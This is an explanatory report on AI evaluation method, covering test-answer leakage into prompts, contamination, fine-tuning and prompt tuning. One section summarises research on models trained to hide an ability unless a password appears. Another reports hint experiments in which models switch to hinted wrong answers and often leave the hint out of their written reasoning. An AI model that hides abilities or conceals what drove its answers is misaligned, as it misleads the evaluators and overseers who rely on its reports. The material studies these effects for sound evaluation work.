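Near-duplicates inflate test scores much more when few-shot examples are retrieved than when they are chosen at random. Suppose that eight of the 100 test questions each have a near-duplicate in the training split, and that the model always answers a question correctly when its near-duplicate is in the prompt and 60% of the time otherwise. Five examples drawn at random from 20 training examples include a given near-duplicate a quarter of the time, which adds 0.8 points to the expected score. Retrieval selects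 the closest matches, so it includes the near-duplicate nearly every time and adds about 3.2 points.

A larger training split widens this difference. With 1,000 training questions, a random draw of five includes a given near-duplicate only 0.5% of the time, while retrieval still finds it. An evaluator who uses retrieval should therefore check for duplicates more thoroughly than one who uses five fixed examples. The evaluator can also save the similarity between each test question and its closest example, read the most similar pairs, and recalculate the score without the test questions that have a near-duplicate.

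### When examples still help newer models

Few-shot examples with written-out reasoning also got earlier models to work through a problem step by step instead of answering straight away, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Many newer models do this without examples, and including them can then make their answers worse.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested this on GSM8K with three models of seven or eight billion weights. They drew between one and 16 examples at random from the training split. The table gives accuracy on the roughly 1,300 test problems, averaged over ten runs.

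| Model | No examples | Best result with training examples | No examples, plus "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B, specialised in maths | 83.8% | 74.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 87.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 80.3% | 81.4% |

The middle column shows the best score from 20 combinations of prompt, number of examples and marking method. This favours the few-shot prompts, but Mathstral still scored almost ten points higher without examples. For Qwen, the gap is only one point, based on the 87.6% it scored with four examples in the paper's full results. The paper's summary gives Qwen's best few-shot score as 83.4%, which would make the gap look larger. Only Llama, which was more likely to answer before reasoning, did much better with examples than with the bare question, and a single line of instruction helped it slightly more.

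Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract the model by making it adapt to someone else's style. Mathstral's score supports this explanation, since it recovered to as much as 83.6%, almost the same as with no examples, when the examples were correct solutions the model had written itself.

Some of the effect of examples comes from showing the model the answer format, not from improving its reasoning. GSM8K's solutions end with four hash marks and the answer, and one of the marking methods looked for that pattern. Under that method, Qwen scored 3.0% with one example in the prompt. When the researchers asked the model to state just its final answer, it scored 86.9%. With 16 examples, Qwen had picked up the pattern and scored 81.1% under the pattern-matching method. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) similarly found that eight retrieved examples mostly did no better than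 a zero-shot prompt and mainly served to align the output format.

The three models in the table date from 2024, so they are weak evidence about the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The few results for newer models are mixed. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning about deliberately absurd versions of the real world, DeepSeek-R1-0528 got everything right without examples and between 88% and 98% with them. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, had an F1 of 0.91 on a classification task with no examples, 0.64 with two, and only about 0.78 with five or eight. The paper suggests that the examples led the model to write longer replies in which the right label came with irrelevant text, in which case part of the drop is due to how the replies were marked.

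Few-shot examples still help other models. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 four examples on text classification tasks, and its scores typically rose by 1–3%. The gains were larger on more subjective tasks, including 3.9% on detecting sarcasm. The smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%, but its score fell by 4.3% on one test of sorting questions by type. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), 16 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of questions about images of materials from 52% to 74%, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy dropped.

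Examples seem to help most when they contain information missing from the question and instructions. Whether a post counts as sarcastic, for instance, depends partly on where the people who labelled the data drew the line, and a few labelled posts show the model where that is. A maths problem already contains everything the model needs. For a reasoning model, it makes sense to start with clear instructions and no examples, then try a few-shot version on the validation split, especially if the task has an unusual format or its own labelling rules. A laboratory that keeps an old five-shot prompt out of habit may underestimate its model. GPT-5.2 is the newest model in any of these comparisons, so the effect of examples on later models is unknown.

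### Fine-tuning on the training split

An evaluator who can change the weights can also fine-tune the model on the training questions. Fine-tuning software gives the model a question, compares the model's output with the correct answer, and adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. It usually goes through the whole set several times, and each pass is called an epoch.

After enough epochs of fine-tuning on 20 questions, a model can repeat the answers from memory. Suppose it answers 45% of the validation questions correctly before fine-tuning and all 20 training questions correctly afterwards. If its validation score is still 45%, it has only memorised the 20 answers. If the validation score rises to 60%, the fine-tuning has changed how the model handles questions it didn't train on.

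The higher score could come from the model learning something new about the subject or from it making better use of knowledge it already had. Either would raise the score on unseen questions, so an evaluator can't tell which happened by using a held-out split, however carefully they built it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines a model as having a capability if the model shows it in response to some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. If the task is translating French words, telling the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt isn't. Fine-tuning data can also either elicit a capability or supply it. A few solved problems show the model what to do, while a million translated sentences could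 teach it French.

The size of the training set therefore helps show whether fine-tuning added knowledge or drew on what the model already had. The answer to a four-choice question carries at most two bits of information, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits, about as much as 75 characters of plain text. That is too little to contain the facts needed to answer thousands of other questions. If fine-tuning on 300 answer letters without explanations produces a large gain on unseen questions, the model probably had most of the knowledge already. The same gain after training on 100,000 worked solutions would be ambiguous, because the model could have learned the knowledge from the solutions.

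Evaluators need to know whether fine-tuning taught the model an ability or brought out an existing one if they want to claim that the model was already capable, or that it was hiding the ability. They don't need to know this to measure what a thief could do with stolen weights and a modest training budget, because the score after such training is the right measure either way.

### Models trained to hide an ability

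To test how well fine-tuning brings out existing abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training capable models to act like weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which they placed before and after the question.

For programming, the researchers trained Deepseek-7B-Coder to give good answers when the prompt contained the password and to imitate Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, when the password was missing or wrong. They then tried to restore the good answers without using the password. The model's score with the password served as the ceiling, a reference point that ordinary evaluations don't have.

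They did the same for mathematics, for MMLU questions and for explaining errors in code. For each task, they divided the problems into four parts:

| Share of problems | Use |
|---|---|
| 10% | training the weak model to attempt the task |
| 40% | training the capable model to hide its ability |
| 30% | trying to bring the ability back |
| 20% | measuring the result |

This report calls the 30% the training split. It contained about 1,150 of the 3,837 programming problems, and the final part contained about 770. The researchers call the final part the validation set and list no separate test split, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

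The main result was that fine-tuning needed very few good solutions. On tasks with long answers, a single one was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. MMLU took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full solution contains more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorise.

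Fine-tuning on one subject also unlocked the model's ability in others. After fine-tuning on 512 solutions from a single area of mathematics, the model did as well across the other areas as it did after training on all of them. The effect was less consistent on MMLU but usually appeared there too, and it occurred even when each subject had its own password. Training on one subject and testing on another therefore gives evaluators another way to look for existing ability. If training on history questions improves a model's physics score, the model can't have learned the extra physics answers from the history questions.

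The quality of the solutions mattered more than their number. When the researchers used solutions from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model became better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below its ceiling, no matter how many solutions it was trained on. They point out that this weakens a safety evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. In a control experiment, training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks, so a little of the recovery seems to come from disrupting the lock rather than from the solutions. The researchers judged this effect too small to explain the main results.

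Sometimes an evaluator has no good solutions to train a model on but can tell whether an answer is right. The researchers tested this case with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and trains on those that score well. In one version, it wrote 640 answers per round for 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 each time. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors, but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B and rarely produced a right answer to learn from. Questions used this way belong in the training split even though the model never sees a written answer, because the answer key determines which answers it trains on.

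The researchers also list reasons to expect less success with abilities that models hide in other ways. A password is a simple rule, and they had trained the model to perform well with it, so the good behaviour was probably easier to bring out than in a realistic case. They tested part of this worry on very small models trained from the start to hide an ability. Fine-tuning still unlocked the ability, but it took two to four times as much data. The study did not test models trained specifically to resist fine-tuning.

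The MMLU result is discouraging for the running example. Its 20 four-choice training questions, with only letters as answers, are probably too few to bring out a hidden ability. Writing out full solutions might help, although Greenblatt and colleagues tested MMLU only without written reasoning. The evaluator could also move 180 questions from validation to training, which would give 200 training questions but leave only 100 for choosing the number of epochs and other settings.

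## Why answers in the prompt inflate the score

Suppose the evaluator pastes all 100 test questions and their correct answers into the prompt, then asks the model those same 100 questions. The model only has to find each question in the list and copy its answer, so it scores close to 100%. If the evaluator then asks a new question on the same subject and of the same difficulty, the model has to work out the answer, and its chance of being right is still about 60%.

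Few evaluators would put test answers in the prompt on purpose, but five or ten can easily end up there by accident. Their effect on the score is simple to calculate.

### How much a leak adds

Let L be the share of test questions whose answers are in the prompt, c the share of those questions that the model gets right, and a its accuracy on unseen questions. Out of N test questions, L·N have leaked, and the model answers c·L·N of them correctly. It has to work out the other (1 − L)·N for itself, and gets a·(1 − L)·N of them right. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

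measured accuracy = L·c + (1 − L)·a.

The score is therefore too high by L·(c − a). The table shows three cases for a model that always copies correctly (c = 1) and answers 60% of unseen questions correctly (a = 0.6).

| Leaked questions | Right by copying | Right without help | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 5 | 57 of 95 | 62% |
| 40 of 100 | 40 | 36 of 60 | 76% |
| 8 of 30 | 8 | 13.2 of 22 | about 71% |

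Eight solved examples is a normal number for a few-shot prompt, but if they come from a 30-question test split, they add almost 11 points to the score.

As with tuning, the confidence interval doesn't show that the score is inflated. For a score of 76% on 100 questions, it runs from 67.6% to 84.4%, which doesn't include the model's real accuracy.

Leakage also shrinks the differences between models, because a weaker model gains more from each leaked answer. Suppose a second model answers 80% of unseen questions correctly. With 40 leaked answers, it scores 88% and the first model scores 76%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. When L reaches 1, the term containing a disappears and the measured accuracy is c. A model that would score 30% without leakage and one that would score 90% then both score about 100%, if both can copy the leaked answers.

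If an evaluator knows that 40 of the 100 answers leaked and that the model copied all of them, they can correct a score of 76 by removing those 40 questions, which leaves 36 correct out of 60, or 60%. If all 100 leaked and the model copied them all, no questions remain after the correction. The evaluator can't recover the model's ability from that score because the score didn't depend on it.

L can be large even when the prompt is short, because it depends on whether each question's own answer is in the prompt when the model answers it. Five fixed examples from the test split give an L of 5%. If the software instead retrieves the five most similar examples from the test file for each question, the most similar example is the question itself, so every prompt contains the answer to its question and L is 100%.

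*The Eval Set That Started Leaking Into Your Prompt* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, describes a team whose benchmark score rose for four quarters in a row while its users became no happier. Someone eventually noticed that the few-shot examples came from the same file as the test questions. The post illustrates the mistake but is not evidence of how often it happens.

### How answers get into a prompt

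An answer can leak without an exact copy of the question. Take the test question from the earlier two-shot prompt, which asks which gas green plants take in to make sugar. The right answer is carbon dioxide, option A. Any of these additions would give it away:

| Route | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Few-shot example from the test split | The question itself, followed by "Answer: A" |
| Paraphrased question | "Photosynthesis uses up which gas from the air? Answer: carbon dioxide" |
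| Hint written after reading a failure | "Remember that plants make sugar from carbon dioxide and give off oxygen." |
| Rule that fits one question | "If a question about plants lists helium as an option, choose A." |

A program can find exact copies in the prompt, but it misses paraphrases. When Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for smaller models in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, they told it not to reuse the situation in any question it had seen, even with new names. They reasoned that a model matches the story and not the names, so replacing Linda and her editors with Sarah and her colleagues still counted as copying. They had no automatic check for paraphrases, so they relied on this instruction alone.

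The hint about carbon dioxide is a leak if the evaluator added it because the model had missed that test question, even though the hint is true and a biology teacher might well say it. The evaluator could have put thousands of other true facts in the prompt, and the test answers determined which one went in.

Hints of this kind also inflate the score more per question than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that the leaked questions are typical, so the model would have got 60% of them right anyway. But an evaluator who reads failures writes hints for questions the model got wrong. If the model answers 60 of the 100 test questions correctly and the hints fix ten of the 40 failures, the score rises to 70%. Leaking the answers to ten questions chosen at random would have raised it to only 64%.

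Mitra and Mahmud measured the effect of such feedback in a small side experiment. The task was to decide whether a statement in court counts as hearsay, and GPT-5 revised the prompt over two rounds. When the revisions didn't use the 64 test questions, accuracy on those questions rose from 68.8% to 73.4%. When GPT-5 received the same questions as feedback, accuracy rose to 95.3%. This was a single run, but the difference of 14 questions out of 64 is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the feedback covered the whole test, nobody can infer the model's accuracy on new statements from the 95.3%.

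People make the same mistake by hand. Mitra and Mahmud point to Trace2Policy, an earlier project on the same hearsay task, in which a human curator also read errors on the held-out questions during the first round of revisions.

A rule that fits one question is harder to spot because it looks like general advice. The helium rule is obvious, but "in questions about gases, prefer the compound to the element" would have the same effect and sounds almost like a principle of chemistry. Counting the questions a rule applies to usually exposes it. If it applies to only one of the benchmark's 400 questions, it stores the answer to that question.

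### Whether models use an answer they are shown

The formula needs a value for c, and setting c = 1 means assuming that the model always takes the answer from the prompt. Experiments with hints show that models often do this, even when the answer is wrong.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question first without a hint and then with each of six hints. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong option, which Young had picked at random. Young cited a Stanford professor in one hint and, in another, told the model that it had chosen that option in a previous conversation. A third hint put the option in a tag labelled as the answer key, as a badly written template might if it printed every field of a question's record. In the other three, Young wrote that the automatic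 grader expected the option, wrote that someone had obtained it by breaking into the answer database, or moved it to position A.

Young counted a hint as effective only if the model switched from another answer to the hinted one. On average, this happened in 20% of cases for the most resistant model, MiniMax-M2.5, and in 45% for the least resistant, Qwen3.5-27B. The claim about the answer database worked best, with 3,232 switches in 5,976 attempts, or about 54%. Moving the option to position A had very little effect.

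These percentages aren't estimates of c, because a model that ignores a leaked answer can still get the question right, and the hints in this experiment pointed to wrong answers, which a capable model has good reason to reject. If a model takes a correct answer from the prompt half the time and otherwise answers with its usual 60% accuracy, c is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.8. In that case, 40 leaked answers raise the score from 60% to 68%, rather than to the 76% it would reach if c were 1. A model is probably more likely to use a solved copy of the exact question than a stray remark, so a value of c near 1 seems reasonable for few-shot leaks.

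Evaluators can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal the copying, because models often leave the hint out. Chen and colleagues studied this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with the same six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in only 39%.

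Young's rates are higher. Across the 12 models, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where a text hint had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints in the new study were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier one, and the judge counted more replies as acknowledgements. A second marking method put the overall rate at 82.6%, so all these percentages are somewhat uncertain.

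They also apply to the full reasoning, which an evaluator can't always see. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Researchers disagree about what the missing acknowledgements mean. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that a model may mention a hint while checking its work even though the hint had no influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers whether a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences without being mentioned.

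This dispute matters less for measuring capability than for safety monitoring. The evaluator only needs to know whether the text in the prompt changed the answers, and can find out as Young did, by running the same questions with and without that text. If deleting one line from the prompt turns three right answers into wrong ones and changes nothing else, that line is worth examining closely.

### When the answers are in the training data

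Test answers can also reach a model through its training data, which is called contamination. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need*, a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer, satirized the problem by presenting a tiny language model that got perfect scores after training only on benchmark data.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) later ran a serious version of the experiment in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained models with 34 to 344 million weights from scratch, mixing 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems into the training text. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum.

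The researchers then reworded the problems and, in a separate test, changed only the numbers. Both times, the contaminated models' scores fell back to almost zero. These models were too small to do competition mathematics, so *a* was close to zero and nearly all of the score came from memory.

In this setting, c also depends on how the evaluator runs the model. The contaminated models had to reproduce a whole solution, and one wrong word could make them fail. At 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of about 40, and the models recalled long solutions less reliably than short ones. Multiple-choice questions lack this protection because the model only has to recall a letter. Even so, *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that models often gave wrong answers to MMLU questions they showed signs of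 having seen in training. Having read a question once among trillions of words helps a model much less than having the answer a few lines above in the prompt.

Contamination still affects recent models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which haven't yet been trained to hold conversations. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models produced other test questions with their correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85% of the science benchmark OpenBookQA and 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in one case including the original typo "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none of OpenBookQA and 9% of HumanEval.

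To correct the scores, the researchers marked every leaked question wrong but kept it in the total. ERNIE's average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points.

The size of ERNIE's fall can exaggerate the effect of leakage, because the correction marks every leaked question wrong. This sets c to zero, so the corrected score is (1 − L)·a, which is well below a when L is large. In the running example with 40 leaked answers, a model whose real accuracy is 60% would score 36%. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE's corrected score is 14.2%, but only 14.6% of the questions counted as not leaked. It therefore answered about 97% of those correctly, close to its uncorrected score of 98.6%.

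We can't tell from the scores whether the model is good at OpenBookQA or had also memorised the remaining questions. The researchers counted only complete matches, so they would have missed any memorised questions that the model didn't reproduce exactly. The corrected figure works as a lower limit and as a penalty for leakage, but it isn't an estimate of what the model can do on new questions.

### Help that is also available for new questions

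Many things in a prompt can legitimately raise the score, including some that contain answers, but only if the same help would be available for a new question outside the test set.

Suppose a company wants a model to answer employees' questions about its staff handbook. If the handbook is in the prompt, the model will find the answer to nearly every test question there. The higher score is a fair forecast, because the model will have the same handbook when employees ask questions next month. The company can also fairly include a list of the 50 questions employees asked last month, with answers, if it will keep that list in the prompt and tests the model on other questions. If it tests the model on those 50 questions, the list leaks the answers.

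Whether material in the prompt is fair depends on what the score is meant to measure. Including a page of physics formulas is reasonable if students will use the model with that page in the prompt. The score then measures how well the model performs when given the formulas. To test whether the model can recall them, an evaluator has to leave the page out.

Who wrote the material matters as well. A formula sheet from a textbook is safe because its author had never seen the test. If the evaluator writes one after reading the test questions, it will tend to include the eight formulas those questions need and leave out the 40 they don't. That selection gives away part of the answers, even if each line looks general.

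METR makes a similar distinction for AI agents. It treats a failure as spurious, and worth fixing, if the model lacked a few generally useful facts that the evaluator could include in every prompt, such as the current date, how the agent's tools work, and what language models tend to be good and bad at. If the model failed because it lacked a fact or hint that only helps with particular tasks, METR counts the failure as a real limitation, since no single piece of text added to every prompt would make up for it.

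For the 400-question benchmark, good general instructions would be to reply with one letter, work through calculations before choosing, and read all four options first. Someone who knew the format but had never seen a question could have written any of these, but could not have written advice about plants, barometers or melting points. If the model keeps making one kind of mistake on the validation questions, an evaluator can describe the principle behind it. Mitra and Mahmud recommend leaving out the example if the only one that comes to mind resembles a question already seen.

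It can be hard to tell later whether a hint is general or was written for a particular test question, which is one reason to keep notes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to document each change to a prompt, why they made it and how it affected the results. A note such as "fixes test question 37" shows that a line was added for one question.

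### Repairing a leak

The evaluator first has to find the leaked questions. Mitra and Mahmud searched their finished prompts and the benchmark files for any run of eight words that appeared in both. Of 19 prompts, 16 had no matches. The matches in the other three were only a stock mathematical phrase or a pattern of true-or-false options, so someone has to read the matches before calling them leaks. The notes on each change are more useful for finding paraphrases and hints, which this check can't detect.

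If the leaked text is in the prompt, the best fix is usually to delete it and rerun all the test questions. The evaluator can replace five examples from the test split with five from the training split, and all 100 questions can then count toward the score again. This works only if nobody used the inflated scores to choose between prompts.

If running the test again is too expensive, the evaluator can drop the leaked questions and rescore the saved answers. In the three cases from the first table, this brings the expected score back to 60% but costs precision:

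| Leaked questions | Questions left | Margin of error at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 95 | ±9.9 points |
| 40 of 100 | 60 | ±12.4 points |
| 8 of 30 | 22 | ±20.5 points |

The evaluator has to drop every leaked question, including the ones the model got wrong. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the answers to 40 of them leaked. The model copied 36 of the leaked answers correctly and got 36 of the other 60 questions right. Dropping all 40 leaked questions gives a score of 36 out of 60, or 60%. Dropping only the 36 it copied correctly keeps the four it got wrong, which lowers the score to 36 out of 64, or about 56%.

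Dropping the affected questions doesn't correct the score if the hints were written after reading the model's failures. In the earlier example, hints on ten failed questions raised the score from 60% to 70%. Without those ten questions, the model gets 60 out of 90 right, or 67%. This is still too high because the evaluator has removed ten questions the model couldn't answer. To get back to 60%, the evaluator has to delete the hints and run the whole test again.

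Evaluators can't fix contamination by deleting text from the prompt, so they may have to drop the affected questions or write new ones. METR advises evaluators to exclude a task if memorisation has significantly raised the model's score on it, and to recompute the weights of the remaining tasks. It asks for specific evidence first, such as long word-for-word quotations from a published solution, or a high score from an agent that shows little understanding of the task. A high score alone isn't enough, because an evaluator who removed every surprisingly good result would underestimate the model.

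Some benchmarks have no training split, so the evaluator has to take few-shot examples from the questions being tested. The evaluator can exclude each question from the examples in its own prompt. With 100 questions, for instance, the software picks five examples for each question from the other 99. No prompt then contains the answer to its own test question, so L is zero, and all 100 questions still count towards the score.

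If four questions share a passage, the software should leave all four out of the examples in the prompt whenever it asks one of them. It should also leave out any near-duplicates. This only prevents answers from leaking through examples that software selects. It can't help with instructions that a person wrote after reading the test, because those stay in the prompt for every question.

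## Tuning prompts and settings on the validation split

Reading failures is the best way to find out what is wrong with a prompt, but writing hints after reading test failures spoils the test. The 280 validation questions are for finding and fixing these problems without looking at test failures.

### The tuning loop

1. Run the starting prompt on all 280 questions and save every reply. Run it a second time without changes to see how much the score moves by itself.
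2. Read the wrong answers and sort them by cause, such as an unreadable reply, a refusal, a slip in arithmetic or a missing fact.
3. Change one thing, aimed at the most common cause.
4. Rerun all 280 questions, including the ones the model already got right.
5. Log the change, the reason for it, and how many answers it fixed and broke.
6. Keep or undo the change according to a rule chosen in advance, then return to step 2.
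7. Stop when a second rule, also chosen in advance, says so.
8. Freeze the configuration by saving the prompt, the solved examples, the model version, all the settings and the marking code.

Here is an invented log for the running example. The evaluator keeps a change if it adds at least six correct answers (about two points) and makes sense to someone who hasn't seen the questions. Tuning stops after two rejected changes in a row.

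| Run | Change | Correct | Fixed | Broken | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting prompt | 140 | | | |
| 1 | None (repeat of run 0) | 141 | 5 | 4 | |
| 2 | Put the letter alone on the last line | 168 | 31 | 3 | keep |
| 3 | Add five solved examples | 170 | 12 | 10 | undo |
| 4 | Work through calculations before choosing | 177 | 17 | 8 | keep |
| 5 | When in doubt, prefer the larger quantity | 184 | 7 | 0 | undo |
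| 6 | Read all four options first | 179 | 9 | 7 | undo and stop |

Run 5 has the best score, but its rule is the overfitted one about larger quantities, which affects only seven questions.

The repeat in run 1 is useful because scores can change even when the prompt doesn't. Mitra and Mahmud ran one prompt twice on 30 competition maths problems with the temperature at zero, which should remove most of the randomness. GPT-4o-mini solved four problems the first time and three the second.

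Counting fixed and broken answers separately shows how much a change affected the model's answers. When Mitra and Mahmud had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for MMLU, the rewrites fixed 31 of GPT-4o-mini's 393 answers and broke 23, for a net gain of only eight. The two counts also help the evaluator judge whether a gain is real. In run 4 of the log, 17 answers improved and eight got worse. If the change had no real effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so an evaluator who tries several changes should expect to see such a split occasionally.

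An evaluator who changes several things at once can't tell which one helped. *DLPO* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied software that rewrites prompts automatically and found that a single update could make a prompt look entirely different. Results also varied a lot between runs. Limiting how many sentences the software could change at each step, and protecting some sentences from change, made tuning more stable and raised accuracy on the two tasks tested. Some settings do have to change together. For example, a model told to reason for longer also needs a higher limit on reply length.

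When a prompt is already good, a strict rule for keeping changes to it will reject most of them. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three programs that rewrite prompts. On GSM8K, where the model already solved about nine in ten of the school maths problems, at most three of each program's 12 updates passed a rule against any drop in validation accuracy.

Without a stopping rule, an evaluator can always try one more idea. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, set a rule in advance for tuning a prompt that extracted facts from hospital discharge notes. A language model rewrote the prompt to remove its systematic disagreements with two others. Tuning would end after five rounds, or earlier if a round reduced the disagreement rate by less than two points, if two rounds in a row brought no improvement, or if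 no remaining pattern of disagreement covered more than 50 cases. It ended after two rounds. Murin then locked all three prompts and used the holdout notes once.

In the invented log, the frozen prompt scores 177 out of 280, or 63.2%, on the validation split. The model in the running example answers 60% of unseen questions correctly, so about nine of the 177 correct answers are luck. The evaluator can't know this until the final test.

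### What to tune, and how hard to work on the baseline

Anything that someone using the model could also set is open to tuning:

- the wording of the instructions and the format of the answer
- the number of solved examples, all drawn from the training split
- the reasoning effort, a setting on many newer models that controls how long they work on a problem before answering
- the sampling, which includes the temperature and the number of answers the model gives before a vote
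- the tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, and the instructions for using them

The evaluator may also fix the marking code if it marks correct answers as wrong, but must then rescore every earlier run with the fixed version. Higher reasoning effort, voting and tools all take extra money and time, so the evaluator should report how much of each was used to achieve any gain.

Many evaluations compare a new model with an old one, or a scaffold with a plain prompt. The comparison is fair only if the evaluator tunes both equally hard. If someone tries 30 prompts for the new model and reuses last year's prompt for the old one, the difference between their scores partly reflects the extra tuning.

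Fu and colleagues' program, TextReg, beat an earlier one, TextGrad, by an average of 7.0 points across four tests. But TextReg had called GPT-4o 174 times to write feedback and revisions, compared with 84 times for TextGrad. When the researchers raised TextGrad's calls to 180 by having it choose among eight rewrites at each step, TextReg's lead shrank to 2.3 points, so about two-thirds of the original lead had come from the extra calls.

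Comparing against a weak prompt causes the same problem. Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, tested several prompt-rewriting programs on hard maths word problems. One of them, MIPROv2, started from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scored 71.1%, and it finished lower, at 68.9%. This would look like a gain of more than six points if compared only with a plain prompt, which scored 62.4%. Another prompt, written for maths problems and never tuned, scored 70.0%. Evaluators should therefore test a few well-known, sensible prompts on the validation split before crediting any technique with an improvement.

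### How an automatic prompt optimiser works

Software called an automatic prompt optimiser can also run the loop, usually with two language models. One, often called the solver, answers the questions, and the other reads the results and rewrites the prompt. The solver's weights do not change.

A well-known optimiser is *GEPA* (2025), short for Genetic-Pareto. It works roughly like this:

1. The solver attempts some questions with the current prompt, and the program saves everything it did, including its reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned.
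2. A language model reads these records and describes in plain words what went wrong.
3. The language model proposes a new prompt that addresses the problem.
4. The program tests the new prompt.
5. The program keeps a pool of good prompts and combines what different ones have got right.

The pool in step 5 is called a Pareto frontier. A prompt stays in it unless some other prompt does at least as well on every question and better on at least one. Suppose prompt A answers 170 of the 280 questions correctly and prompt B answers only 150, but B solves ten that A misses. GEPA can keep both and look for a prompt that combines their strengths, whereas choosing by average score would discard B.

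This method is appealing because written feedback contains more information than a score. *GEPA* reports that the optimiser can often make a large improvement after only a few attempts at the questions, and that it beat MIPROv2 by more than ten points. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 attempts in the same comparison.

A prompt optimiser needs three separate sets of questions, because the model that rewrites the prompt sees the correct answers to the questions it studies. Mitra and Mahmud list the splits used in GEPA's published tests. On PUPA, which tests whether a model can remove private details from a request, GEPA had 111 questions for optimisation, 111 for validation and 221 for testing. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 90 problems from 2022 to 2024 were used for training and validation, and the 30 problems from 2025 were used for testing.

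The running example has only 20 training questions, so the evaluator would divide the validation split in two before starting an optimiser:

| Job | Questions | Are the answers visible to the rewriting model? |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt questions, diagnose failures and rewrite the prompt | 140 of the 280 validation questions | yes |
| Score the candidates and choose one | the other 140 validation questions | no |
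| Measure the final prompt | 100 test questions | no |

Using fewer validation questions makes the choice of prompt less reliable. With 140 questions instead of 280, the chance of picking the better of two prompts that differ by four points falls from 93% to 86%.

Some optimisers use the same questions to write prompts and to choose between them, so an evaluator has to check which questions each step uses. Mitra and Mahmud's optimiser, RFDPO, gives GPT-5 every question from a "mining" set, with its correct answer, and asks for a new prompt. From the second round, it also gives GPT-5 every validation question whose result changed after the last rewrite, along with the correct answer. GPT-5 can therefore tailor its instructions to the questions used to choose between prompts. Mitra and Mahmud acknowledge this and treat their validation scores as tuning results, not independent evidence.

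Their program also uses each new prompt as the starting point for the next, even if its score is lower, and can't return the original prompt once GPT-5 has changed it. Evaluators should always keep the original among the candidates in case none of the rewrites helps.

### How much of a validation gain survives

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that overfitting is common when there are few questions to tune on. Very small samples are also a poor guide to which prompt is best. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* tested nine language models on facts such as people's birthplaces. For each of 41 types of fact, the researchers had about 12 candidate prompts and five solved examples. Prompts chosen using only the five examples were 5–7 points less accurate than the best prompt. The researchers identified the best prompt from its accuracy on a much larger held-out set and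 seem to have reported its accuracy on the same questions, so luck probably accounts for part of this gap. For most of the models, choosing with five examples had only about a 56% chance of beating a random choice.

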